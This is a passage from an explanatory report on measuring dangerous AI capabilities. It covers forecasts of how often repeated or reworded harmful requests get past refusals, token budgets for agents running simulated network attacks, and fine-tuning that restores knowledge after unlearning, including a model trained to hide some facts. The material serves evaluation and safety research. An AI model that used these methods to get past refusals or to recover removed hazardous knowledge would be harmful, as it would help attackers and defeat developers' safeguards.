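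If 40% of the questions are still unanswered after 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the forecast share still unanswered after 1,000 attempts is $0.4 \times 0.1^{0.3}$, or about 20%. The model is therefore expected to answer about half of the remaining questions in the next 900 attempts.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, using two models (GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B), three automatic methods for getting past refusals, and two graders. For each of the twelve combinations, they made 10,000 attempts per request to get a reliable success rate for 1,000 attempts, then tried to predict that rate from 100 attempts per request. SABER's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline.

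The baseline takes the share of hits for each question as its true $q$ and puts it into the formula for repeated attempts. If a question has no hits in 100 attempts, the baseline sets its $q$ to zero and predicts that it will never produce a hit. SABER treats the $q$ of such a question as unknown but probably low. In one combination, the true success rate after 1,000 attempts was 88.6%. The baseline predicted 67.0% and SABER predicted 82.5%, which was SABER's largest error.

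The method can also estimate how many attempts a user needs to reach a given success rate. In three combinations, Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to predict how many would bring the rate to 95%. The predictions were 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

These results are good, but they come from favourable conditions. The true success rates after 1,000 attempts were all between 72% and 100%, so the predictions had little room for error. A developer who claims that a model lacks dangerous knowledge expects rates near zero, and no one has published a test of SABER in that range. The forecast also covers only ten times as many attempts as the test. SABER's predictions were too low in nine of the twelve combinations, which is worse for a safety claim than being too high.

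The Beta distribution passed statistical checks of fit in nine of the twelve combinations. In the other three, Feng and colleagues found unusually many questions with a $q$ near 0 or 1. SABER can provide a confidence interval for its forecasts, but the interval covers only the uncertainty in $\alpha$ from the limited sample. If the Beta distribution has the wrong shape, the true value may lie far outside the interval.

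### Why straight-line fits go wrong

A simpler approach is to plot the success rate for small numbers of attempts on logarithmic axes, draw a straight line through the points and extend it. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explains why this often fails. An ordinary straight-line fit assumes that the points are independent and equally precise, but they all come from the same answers, and some are much more precise than others. More importantly, the power law that would put the points on a straight line may only set in after many attempts.

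For example, suppose the share of questions unanswered after $N$ attempts is $0.9/N + 0.1/N^{0.1}$. The first term is larger at the start, and the second is larger later. A straight line through the values for one and ten attempts predicts that 0.5% will be unanswered after 1,000 attempts, but the true figure is 5%. In this example the line overstates the risk, and in the experiments by Kazdan and colleagues such lines often predicted success rates above 100%.

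Kazdan and colleagues fit a Beta distribution to the numbers of hits, much as SABER does, but they also choose which questions to sample. They always give the next attempt to the question with the fewest hits so far, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts. Easy questions need few attempts, because a forecast for 1,000 attempts is the same whether a question's $q$ is 0.25 or 0.75. The forecast depends on the shape of the distribution near zero, which the hard questions determine. The researchers had 10,000 recorded attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems from coding contests, mathematics and a set of harmful requests. Their predictions were the closest to the true rates across the models and datasets they tried.

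The coding and mathematics problems make this evidence more relevant to dangerous knowledge than tests of refusals alone. A safety-trained model that complies once in 1,000 attempts had the knowledge all along but usually refused, whereas a model that solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts is limited by its ability. The same kind of forecast worked for both, though Kazdan and colleagues couldn't check success rates below about one in 10,000.

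Including more questions can also help. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues limited to 10,000 answers in total, the estimate of $\alpha$ was most stable with about 10 answers to each of 1,000 questions. This design works well for predicting an average over questions, but ten answers give very little information about any one question.

### Forecasting the worst query

An average over questions can also hide the query that matters most. If one wording in 50,000 reliably brings out dangerous information, a test with 1,000 queries will probably miss it, but somebody will probably send it when users send millions of queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly researchers at Anthropic, therefore forecast the highest $q$ among a large number of queries. They call $q$ the elicitation probability of a query.

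Their method converts each elicitation probability into an elicitation score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln q).$$

The score rises with $q$, and any score, however high, converts back into a probability below one. A straight line through the scores can therefore never predict an impossible probability. The forecast has four steps:

1. Calculate the score of every query in the test.
2. Take the ten highest scores. The highest of $m$ scores represents the top $1/m$ of queries, the second highest the top $2/m$, and so on.
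3. Fit a straight line, $\ln(\text{share}) = a\psi + b$, to these ten points. Its slope $a$ is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores.
4. For $M$ queries in use, find the score at which the line reaches a share of $1/M$. This is $\psi_M = -(\ln M + b)/a$, which converts back into the probability $q = e^{-e^{-\psi_M}}$.

The line has some basis in extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random values approximately follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the logarithm of the share of values above a high threshold falls in a roughly straight line as the threshold rises. They call this the Gumbel-tail method. They chose the Gumbel type by analogy with the regular gains that models make from more training, and they don't claim to have proved that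 it applies.

Suppose that in a test with 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest $q$ is one in a million and the highest is one in 10,000. (For simplicity, the line here passes exactly through these two points.) The forecast then continues like this:

| Number of queries | Highest $q$ to expect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | test |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | test |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | forecast |

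The four probabilities, written as powers of ten, have exponents of −6, −4, −2.7 and −1.8. Each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by a third, so $-\ln q$ follows a power law in the number of queries. In this example, no query in the test had more than a one-in-10,000 chance of success, but extrapolating from the test predicts that a user with the worst of 100,000 queries would need about 180 attempts for a 95% chance of success.

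### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous topics in biology and chemistry and had a helpful-only model write 100,000 queries on each. They tested two Claude models, 3.5 Sonnet and 3 Haiku, and their base versions from before chat training. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest $q$ among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Sampling at this scale would have taken too much compute, so they computed the probability of one fixed target sentence for each topic, which takes a single pass through the model.

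The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Forecasts from larger tests were more accurate. The average error was between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude with 1,000 test queries, and mostly around 2 with 100.

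As a baseline, Jones and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which is equivalent to fitting a log-normal distribution to $-\ln q$. The baseline's average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail method. An unbiased method would underestimate about half the time, so the Gumbel-tail method tends to overestimate, which is the more cautious error. The baseline did worse because it gave each of the many ordinary queries as much weight as each of the few with the highest scores.

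The same line can predict the chance that at least one harmful answer appears when users send every query once. For queries with elicitation probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_M$, this chance is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{M}(1-q_i).$$

The chance of getting at least one dangerous response can be high even if no single query is likely to produce one. With 100,000 queries that each have a $q$ of one in 100,000, it is 63%. For up to 500,000 queries, the forecasts from 1,000 test queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

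Angell and colleagues object that the probability of a fixed, handcrafted sentence is only a stand-in for the chance of a harmful answer. It leaves out every other wording, so the probabilities in the main experiment are too low to be estimates of real risk. The experiment does show that the highest values tend to grow in a regular way, but not whether they grow in the same way when every correct answer counts.

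Jones and colleagues tested this in a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They counted an answer as a hit if it contained a keyword for the topic, and drew 100 answers to each query, or 500 where hits were rare. Their forecasts were off by only 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 1.5. They correctly forecast 75% of the cases in which the highest $q$ was below one half in the test but above it among the later queries. This is encouraging, but the task was easier than the main one because the deployment sets had at most 10,000 queries, the probabilities were large enough to measure with a few hundred answers, and an answer could contain the keyword without being useful.

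### Different wordings and different users

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. This was true in their experiments because the same model wrote both sets from the same instructions. A developer could approximate this by testing with queries from earlier users or from a small trial release. But someone who wants to build a weapon may not resemble those users. Feng and colleagues likewise say that their $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are specific to one set of questions and one method of asking, and may change if either does.

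Even small changes in a request's wording can greatly change $q$. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. The rewordings often changed $q$ by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated $q$ was about one in eight million with the original wording and 0.28 with the most effective rewording. An evaluator could draw 4,300 answers to the original wording, almost certainly see no hit, and report less than an even chance of a hit in 1,000 attempts. A user who happened to use the most effective rewording would probably succeed within three attempts.

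This example is the most effective of 25 rewordings, so a typical one would have less effect. Part of the effect probably comes from the model's refusals, which may depend on phrasing more than its knowledge does. A helpful-only model might be less sensitive, though Angell and colleagues tested only safety-trained ones. A practical remedy is to draw a new wording from a fixed source for each attempt. The zero-hit limit then applies to the average $q$ over all the wordings from that source, but it doesn't cover wordings the source would never produce.

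Forecasts become possible again when the test includes many wordings. Angell and colleagues put a random 30% of the 7,725 rewordings into a test set and used them to predict the highest $q$ among the rest. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of queries with a $q$ of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $M$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is $1 - F(\tau)^M$. The predictions were accurate, but because the split was random, almost every request had some of its wordings in the test set. The experiment therefore shows that a test can predict the highest $q$ among new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting it for requests on new topics.

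All of these methods also assume that users don't learn from failure. SABER and the method of Kazdan and colleagues treat each attempt as an independent draw with the same $q$. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude users who revise their prompt after seeing what went wrong, and Jones and colleagues likewise describe their users as non-adaptive. A user who adapts can raise $q$ from one attempt to the next, so a forecast based on independent attempts may be too low. The assumption is reasonable for an automatic script that keeps sending queries from a fixed source.

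### A tail that the test has not reached

Extending a line works only if the pattern in the test continues beyond it. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an expert who asks much more effective questions than everyone else. A test with 1,000 randomly chosen queries has only about a 10% chance of including at least one from such an expert. Otherwise, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary users, and the line shows only how risk grows among them. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test may be too small to reach the extreme tail, and that a fit to only ten points depends heavily on which queries the test includes.

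They also never tested their method at the scale of a real release. Their largest extrapolation was from 100 queries to 90,000, a factor of 900. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would be a factor of a million. They expect the line to continue, but when they used their forecasts to choose between models for writing test queries, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and this error grew the further they extrapolated. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tries to make the tail itself more regular. It randomly divides training tasks into a small set for fitting the forecast and a larger one that simulates deployment, and fine-tunes the model so that the forecast from the small set predicts the results on the larger one. Both sets contain the same kinds of task, so this training alone doesn't show that the forecast will hold for other kinds.

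SABER has a similar difficulty with very small values of $q$. Under a Beta distribution, every question has a $q$ above zero, so a user would get them all answered with enough attempts. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share $\pi$ of the questions has a $q$ of exactly zero, so the success rate levels off at $1-\pi$. But a small test can't reliably distinguish zero from nearly zero. Suppose a test makes 100 attempts at each of 50 questions and gets no hits. If every question had a $q$ of one in 10,000, this would happen about 61% of the time. A user who made 10,000 attempts per question would then get about 32 of the 50 answered, compared with none if $q$ were zero.

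If the whole test contains no hits, SABER can't produce a useful forecast. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that best fit such a result put nearly every $q$ at zero, and so predict that no number of attempts will succeed. The Gumbel-tail method also fails when the elicitation probabilities come from sampling, because it needs at least ten queries with some hits. It can still work if the evaluator calculates the probability of a fixed sentence, since even a value of one in a billion provides a usable score. But the forecast then covers only that sentence, so an evaluator who wants to count every correct answer has to use the zero-hit limit.

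## Token budgets, retries and feedback

Many dangerous tasks take more than one response. To break into a computer network, for example, a model has to explore it, try something, read the result and change its plan, perhaps hundreds of times. An agent is a model that works this way, using tools such as a command line. Evaluators usually decide when to stop an agent by setting a token budget, a limit on how many tokens it may read and write on one task. Agents usually reread their earlier work at every step, so a run can use millions of tokens even if the agent writes only a small part of them. If the budget runs out before the agent finishes, the test records a failure, even if the agent was one step from the end.

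### How success grows with the budget

The evaluator doesn't need a separate test for every budget. It is enough to let each run continue up to a high limit and note how many tokens it had used when it first succeeded. For $R$ runs, the cumulative success curve is

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} s_i \,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t).$$

Here $s_i$ is the final score of run $i$ (in most tests, 1 for success and 0 for failure), and $\kappa_i$ is the number of tokens the run had used when it reached that score. The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If three of five runs succeed, after 0.5, 4 and 20 million tokens, the curve is at 20% for a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% for 10 million and 60% for 50 million.

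If the score is still rising at the token limit, it is only a lower bound. This point is central to the advice in AISI's *More compute, more capability*. An agent told it has 50 million tokens may also work more slowly than one told it has a million, so its score after the first million may understate what an agent limited to a million would achieve.

### One long run or several short ones

The same number of tokens can pay for one long run or several shorter ones. Let $q(t)$ be the chance that one run succeeds within $t$ tokens. A single run with the whole budget $B$ then succeeds with probability $q(B)$, while $k$ independent runs with equal shares of the budget produce at least one success with probability

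$$1 - \bigl(1 - q(B/k)\bigr)^k.$$

Whether one long run or several short ones work better depends on the task. Suppose the budget is 10 million tokens, and a task takes at least 5 million tokens of work. One long run might succeed 60% of the time, but ten runs of 1 million each would always fail. Now suppose that success depends on starting with the right idea, and a run of 1 million tokens succeeds 20% of the time. Extending that run to 10 million raises its success rate only to 30%, because the agent rarely gives up a wrong idea, while ten runs of 1 million produce at least one success 89% of the time.

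Real agent tasks often resemble the first example. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that successful runs on any one task tend to need similar numbers of tokens, measured on a logarithmic scale. The chance of success therefore stays near zero until the token budget approaches that range, then rises quickly. Below that range, repeating the attempt gains almost nothing, so the forecasts for repeated answers to a single prompt don't carry over to longer runs.

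Averaging these steep curves over many tasks produces a smooth one. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. We would expect this if the tasks' token requirements were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, because each doubling would then bring a similar number of additional tasks within reach.

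### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI, tested three Claude Opus models (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three GPT models (5, 5.2 and 5.4) to find out how much the usual budgets leave out. It used five benchmarks on software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. It also analysed data AISI had already collected on two cybersecurity tests: 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must exploit a security flaw to obtain hidden text, and The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network.

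On the five main benchmarks, each model made ten runs per task. In five of those runs, it learned after each submission whether the answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had scored). In the other five, it learned only that its answer had been saved. A run could include up to 999 submissions. Whenever the history grew beyond 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary so that the run could exceed the amount of text the model can take in at once. A run also ended if a judge model found that the tested model had submitted the same answer at least three times in a row.

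The table shows the average gain when the token budget rises from the highest level that published tests usually allow to the level used in this study. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Tested budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
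| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |

The ± figures appear to be the spread between models. On Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, they are nearly as large as the averages, so some models must have gained far more than 12 points and others very little. The FrontierMath result also comes from only 12 problems.

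The 0.3-point gains on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench are not comparable, because the budget less than doubled on SWE-Bench Pro, leaving little room for a gain, but rose more than 600-fold on HealthBench. Relative to the increase in budget, TerminalBench rose almost as steeply as FrontierMath, though it looks nearly flat in the fourth column because its budget increased only slightly. The effect is easier to see from a lower starting budget. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved results on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

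On the capture-the-flag tasks, the limit was 50 million tokens, and all ten models tested were still improving when they reached it. About 8% of the tasks fell only to runs that used more than 10 million tokens. The second result is the more informative one, because "still improving" is easy to satisfy. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the limit as

$$g = \frac{S(\text{limit}) - S(\text{limit}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

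and call a curve flat if $g$ is below one percentage point per tenfold increase. With five runs on each of 71 tasks, a model makes 355 runs, so two successes in the second half of the budget are enough to count as improvement. On FrontierMath, a single one is enough.

### Ten runs instead of one

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one run that had the whole budget with ten runs that shared it. A task counted as solved if any of the ten succeeded.

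| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Budget above which ten runs do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

On the first two benchmarks, a model answers questions without tools, and starting a new attempt soon becomes more useful than continuing an old one. On the other three, the agent builds up work in a computer environment, and splitting a small budget leaves every run too short. For the three newest models, ten short runs on FrontierMath did worse than one long run even with the full budget of 10 million tokens.

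Part of the HealthBench gain may come from errors by the grader, a small model. When McFadyen and colleagues compared a sample of its scores with those of two stronger models, its scores were more than 0.2 too high on 17% of the answers and more than 0.2 too low on 18%, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. They argue that such errors cancel out, which is true of an average but not of the best of ten runs, where one score that is too high can turn a failure into a success. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is much more secure, because the same grader wrongly accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers there.

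Other evidence favours independent attempts more strongly. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that after the first few summaries of their history, coding agents improved no faster than independent attempts would, so larger budgets favoured more parallel sessions. This is compatible with Jorgensen and colleagues' finding if a run must first be long enough to finish the task and further tokens are better used on new runs. An evaluator with a large budget would do well to try both longer runs and more runs.

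### What newer models do with more tokens

A test with a fixed token budget may underestimate newer models more than older ones. On the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models scored higher and, once they had begun to succeed, gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens. Ranking the models by release date gave almost the same order as ranking them by this gain on the capture-the-flag tasks (a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) and a fairly similar order on the other two (0.60). Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench showed little or no such pattern. Newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, and less by using fewer tokens.

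The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from AI, reaches a different conclusion about the gain per token. Its *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds no consistent trend in that gain. It does find that performance levels off at some token budget for models from every release period, and that this budget has grown over time. Both analyses imply that a budget that was generous for last year's models may be too small for this year's.

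Some of the extra tokens reflect bigger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from using ever more tokens on the same task for a small improvement. People also need more hours for a longer job, which doesn't mean they are bad at it. AISI's data fit this view. For 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent needed with the time a skilled person would take. A task that takes a person ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these may include the most dangerous ones.

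### Simulated attacks on company networks

The Last Ones has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Linus Folkerts and colleagues, who described the test in 2026, gave models between 10 and 100 million tokens. No model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million, according to AISI, so none would have appeared capable of it in a test that stopped at 10 million. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that performance would probably have kept improving beyond 100 million, especially for recent models.

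In that later round of testing, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. The Mythos version also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulated attack that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. Both attacks were on small, undefended networks that the models had access to from the start.

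In December 2026, AISI published results for a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their safeguards switched off, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Under the 50-million-token limit from the capture-the-flag tasks, at least half of its runs would have failed.

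GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence than the other two models' successes because, as AISI pointed out, better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results. But the test was also easier than a real attack, because no human defenders watched the network and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

### A low limit for comparing models

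AISI uses a limit of only 2.5 million tokens per task when it tracks progress over time. It estimates each model's time horizon, the length of cybersecurity task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. Using the same budget for every model makes the results comparable over the years. Without the limit, the best models would also succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. AISI says that the limit understates what models can do.

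Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's time horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and that of the best current models from roughly 2 hours to 14. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the horizon grew about 60% faster at the higher budget, which cuts its doubling time by more than a third. The low limit is reasonable for ranking models, but a developer can't use it to argue that a model is unable to carry out a long attack.

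Higher limits are affordable for a single run. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never more than $60, though a full evaluation needs many tasks and several runs of each. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI on these tests, suggests looking at the cost per success, the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. This cost tends to fall as the token budget grows, then rise once the extra tokens mostly go to runs that will fail anyway.

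The token budget with the lowest cost per success is a good guide to the cost of an attack, but it can be too small to test a model's ability. Suppose ten short runs cost $2 each and one succeeds, while ten long runs cost $10 each and four succeed. The cost per success rises from $20 to $25, although the long runs succeed four times as often. The extra $5 would hardly deter an attacker who needs only one success.

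### Who recognises the right answer

Retries help only if somebody can tell when one has worked. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much this matters by comparing the share of runs that were right on the first submission with the share that were right on any submission. The comparison excludes the cybersecurity tests because agents on those tasks always learned whether they had succeeded.

| Benchmark | Gain from retries without feedback | Gain from retries with feedback |
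|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 points | 16.0 points |
| HealthBench | 12.7 points | 15.7 points |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 points | 12.4 points |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 points | 7.5 points |

Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam and a smaller but clear difference on SWE-Bench Pro. On the other three benchmarks, its effect on eventual success was not statistically significant. One reason may be that a model answering an expert question from memory has nothing to test, while an agent that writes code can often test it and so get some feedback even if the evaluator provides none.

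When models received feedback on Humanity's Last Exam, they kept searching, and 90% of the gain came within the first 13 submissions. Most of these submissions were short answers, and some may have been guesses. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions to prevent models from trying every option, but models can still do this to some extent when the answer is a small whole number.

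The condition with feedback suits a user who can easily check each result, such as someone trying passwords or software exploits. Here an evaluator should allow many attempts, report success or failure after each one, and count the task as solved if any attempt works. McFadyen and colleagues likewise regard this condition as most realistic where an external check already exists, such as running code or verifying a formal proof.

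A novice who asks for hazardous biological or chemical advice usually has no such check. The condition without feedback is closer to this case, but even its 9.3 points are probably too high for a novice, because a run counted as successful if any submission was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or only the last submission, success rates without feedback fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. Success rates did not drop on SWE-Bench Pro, because models kept the right answer once they found it.

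Users without expertise can instead take the most common of many answers, which works if the model is right more often than it makes any one mistake. They can also ask another model to pick the best answer, which recovered much of the lost performance on some benchmarks in a small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues. But *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models and found that they often produced a right answer but failed to select it, which made parallel attempts less useful than they could have been.

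An expert with bad intentions falls in between, and can quickly reject many wrong answers but not all of them. A developer who claims that a model lacks the knowledge should use the condition with feedback, since any correct answer disproves the claim. If the claim is only that the model wouldn't help a novice, the developer can count just the answer the novice would end up with, but the result is weak evidence about users who know more.

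### Why a curve may go flat

On HealthBench, the curves for all six models flattened within the usual 16,000 tokens, but this doesn't show that more computation wouldn't help, because most of the additional budget went unused. Without feedback, every HealthBench run ended because the agent had started to repeat itself, as did 98% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam and 66% on TerminalBench. Most of these runs therefore stopped before reaching the limit of 5 or 10 million tokens. The flat curves show how the models performed when they could submit answers until they repeated themselves, not how they would perform with millions of tokens of productive work.

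Other parts of the set-up can have a similar effect. A step or time limit may end a run before the tokens run out, and a summary of earlier work may leave out details that the agent needs later. The models in the AISI study could use at most 16,000 tokens for reasoning before each action, and on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam they had no tools, so they couldn't look anything up or calculate with a program. Readers of other evaluations often can't check whether the set-up had such effects. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 published sources on these benchmarks and found that 42 didn't state a token limit and 57 didn't state a step limit.

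When accuracy stops rising with more tokens, using the same tokens differently can show whether the model or the set-up is responsible. *ParaThinker* (2025) did this for models that reason in a single long text. Accuracy levelled off as the text grew longer, but a majority vote over 64 separate attempts of 32,000 tokens each was much more accurate than any single attempt. The plateau therefore came from how the model used its tokens.

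Gains from independent attempts can level off as well. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a fairly small model a budget of 100 agents on 12 long, automatically scored tasks, including software exploits and formal proofs. On ten of the 12 tasks, ten teams of ten cooperating agents did better than 100 agents working alone. They also did better than one team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers compared the two. An evaluator who had tested only independent agents would have seen performance level off early and might have mistaken that for the model's limit.

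Some plateaus are real, however. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest of the five models both levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at an early stage and Claude Mythos Preview after completing most of the steps. METR (2026) expects that on most tasks today, agents stop benefiting from additional spending sooner than people do. MIRI's analysis also suggests that using more tokens is an inefficient substitute for a better model, since a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 25 times as much computation when it runs to get the same result.

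Scores on knowledge tests could plausibly reach a real plateau as the token budget grows, because more tokens won't supply a fact that a model never learned and can neither derive nor look up. McFadyen and colleagues mention this as one possible explanation for the plateau on HealthBench, along with an unsuitable scaffold and a grader that no longer registers improvements. But Humanity's Last Exam also tests expert knowledge without tools, and the larger budget raised scores there by about 12 points. None of the seven benchmarks covers biological or chemical weapons, so evaluators can't assume that scores on such questions would follow either pattern and have to measure how they change with the budget.

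## Fine-tuning, and models that hold back what they know

Repeated sampling and larger token budgets find knowledge only if the model has a realistic chance of using it in an answer. If training has reduced the chance of a correct answer to one in a trillion per attempt, practically any sampling test will miss the knowledge. But the weights may still hold almost everything needed to give the answer, and a small change to them could make the answer common again.

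Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a comparatively small set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are demonstrations (questions with good answers), and each training step adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but the model has to succeed occasionally. If it succeeds once in a trillion attempts, every answer gets the same low score and there is nothing to reinforce.

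### Restored or newly taught

A model that answers correctly after fine-tuning may have already known the answer, or may have learned it from the fine-tuning examples. To tell these apart, an evaluator can randomly split a set of facts into two groups, train the model on one, and test it on the other. The training may undo a general tendency to withhold such facts, but it can't teach the model the facts in the test group unless they can be worked out from those in the training group.

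Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used this control on models after unlearning. They also define what it would mean for knowledge to be gone. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights after the original training and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The unlearning has removed the answer if

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0,$$

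where $I$ is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity gives no information about the other. The World Health Organization, for instance, dates from 1948. If a model has truly lost this fact, its weights should look no different from those it would have had if the right answer were 1949. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on the left-out facts as an estimate.

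They applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned each resulting model on 628 multiple-choice questions and tested it on 157 others. Their measure is the recovery rate:

$$R = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning}}.$$

For knowledge from the original training, such as the dates of historical events, $R$ was at least 88% for every method, so most of the knowledge had survived. $R$ overstates how much survived because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 60% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% means that the unlearned model regained about 79% of the original's advantage over random guessing.

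Deeb and Roger checked whether the fine-tuning itself taught the answers by using randomly generated birthdays of invented people. A model with no earlier exposure to these birthdays scored at most 31.2% on the ones left out of fine-tuning, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions might still teach test-taking shortcuts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP. Such a shortcut could inflate recovery on WMDP, but it is unlikely to do so on historical dates, where every option is a year and recovery was also high.

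By contrast, when Deeb and Roger first taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods. They suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes facts learned that way easier to remove. The TOFU benchmark also uses fine-tuning, to teach a model about invented authors. If Deeb and Roger are right, such benchmarks make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from the original training.

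The control also weakens an earlier argument about WMDP. Li and colleagues had found almost nothing with linear probes in a model treated with RMU, which seemed to confirm that the model had lost the knowledge. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned Li and colleagues' published RMU version of Zephyr-7B, and most of the lost accuracy came back. A probe measures only the model's activations, so it can miss knowledge that is still in the weights.

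A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. If a model hid every fact in a different part of its network, learning to reveal some facts might not help it reveal the others. Deeb and Roger tried a milder version of this by training a model to hide some birthdays while still giving others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and fine-tuning brought it back to 83%. The control is also unsuitable for skills, because practice on some programming problems makes a model better at the rest. Success on the left-out problems may therefore come from new learning.

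### How much sampling misses after unlearning

Fine-tuning isn't the only alternative to sampling. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, compared sampling with a prompting method and with quantisation, a common way to save memory by storing each weight less precisely. They tested three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters after six kinds of unlearning. Their recovery rate is the share of successfully unlearned questions that the model answers correctly again. For direct questions to Qwen3-14B, the results were:

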